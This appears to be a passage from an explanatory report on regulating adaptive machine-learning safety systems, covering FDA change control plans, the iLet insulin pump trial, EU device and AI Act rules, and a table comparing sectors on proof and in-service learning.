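Since 2022, US law has allowed predetermined change control plans. In such a plan, the manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, the data and tests it will use for each, the results a new version must achieve, and the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the manufacturer can make those changes without another application. The FDA's guidance, finalised in December 2024, covers changes the software makes automatically as well as those engineers release. A similar plan for the brake network might permit monthly retraining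 as long as a verifier proves that each new version commands at least 6 m/s² at reported distances up to 30 metres.

In February 2020, before the law existed, the FDA authorised Caption Guidance together with a plan for later changes to its algorithm. The software uses AI to show an operator how to move an ultrasound probe over a patient's heart. In the supporting study, eight nurses with no ultrasound experience scanned 240 patients, and their images were good enough to judge the size and function of the heart's main pumping chamber in 98.8 per cent of cases. A bad image can delay a diagnosis, but the software does not move anything or deliver a drug, so the FDA's acceptance of the plan is weak evidence of how regulators would treat a brake or drug pump controlled by machine learning.

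The iLet insulin pump, which the FDA cleared in May 2023, is more relevant. It bases its first doses on the patient's weight and then keeps adjusting them to the patient. In a 13-week trial, Steven Russell and colleagues gave it to 219 people with type 1 diabetes, while 107 continued with their usual care. Average blood glucose fell with the pump, and time in the target range was 11 percentage points higher than with usual care. There were 17.7 episodes of severe low blood glucose per 100 patient-years with the pump and 10.8 with usual care, a difference that could be due to chance.

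The pump complicates the argument that a test result holds only for the version tested. It adapted differently to each of the 219 patients, so the trial tested its method of adapting rather than one set of parameters. A trial can test adaptation this way when the population is large, each system adapts separately, and the tolerable failure rate is high enough to measure. If a car is allowed to fail only once in ten million encounters, that rate is too low to measure in a trial.

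In the EU, notified bodies assess most such devices under the Medical Device Regulation. Guidance from their associations treats devices that learn in the field as uncertifiable unless the manufacturer keeps them within the range it has validated. At least one device that adapts to its user, the insulin program CamAPS FX, has had European certification since 2020. The AI Act has a provision similar to the American plans. It does not count changes as substantial modifications if the manufacturer defined them at the first assessment. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed adding such plans to the device rules, a change that Parliament and the member states must approve.

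### Is a guarantee a precondition?

| Sector | Is mathematical proof required? | What regulators accept | May the system learn in service? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation, EU | No | Learning assurance and tests on independent data; no learned components at levels A and B at first | No |
| Aviation, US | No | Evidence agreed case by case, so far at level D | Not in initial approvals |
| Road, EU and UN | No | Safety case, audits, tests and monitoring | No general ban, but changes to approved functions need a new approval |
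| Road, US | No | The manufacturer's own certification | No general federal ban |
| Machinery, EU | No | Independent assessment of self-evolving safety functions | Yes, within limits that exclude hazardous changes |
| Medicine, US | No | Bench tests and clinical studies | Yes, within what the FDA has authorised |
| Medicine, EU | No | Assessment by a notified body, with clinical evidence | Rarely, and only within the validated range |

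None of these sectors has a legal requirement for a guarantee in the sense of a proven or statistical limit on what the whole machine does. EASA's generalisation bounds and the EU's figure for road deaths come close, but the bounds apply only to the network, and the figure is only indicative.

In practice, a manufacturer can hardly do without a proof if its machine changes its own safety-critical behaviour and is allowed to fail only very rarely. The Machinery Regulation, for example, requires the manufacturer to rule out hazardous changes that the machine has not made yet. It can do this with a limit proven for every permitted change or with a proven filter, but not with testing. At aviation levels A and B, even a proof about the network would not currently be enough, because the authorities have not agreed on how to assess one. At these levels, it is more practical to prove a conventional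 fallback and give the learned component a less critical role.

Most frozen models can be deployed without a guarantee, both legally and in practice. Manufacturers have deployed driving systems and diagnostic software on the basis of test results, clinical studies and a written argument.
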